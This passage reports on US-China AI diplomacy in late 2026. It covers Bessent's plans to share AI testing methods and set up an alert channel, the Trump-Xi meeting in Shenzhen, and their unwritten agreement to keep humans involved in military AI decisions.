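Before the leaders met again, Bessent described somewhat broader plans. He said the dialogue in Shenzhen would involve sharing methods for testing AI as well as creating the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help with pacing, because two governments can't agree to stop at a dangerous capability until they agree on how to recognise it.

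Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and added that this would not affect the competition between their countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

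VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it, so a developer could comply fully while training models as quickly as before. It remains unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November or exchanged any testing methods. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
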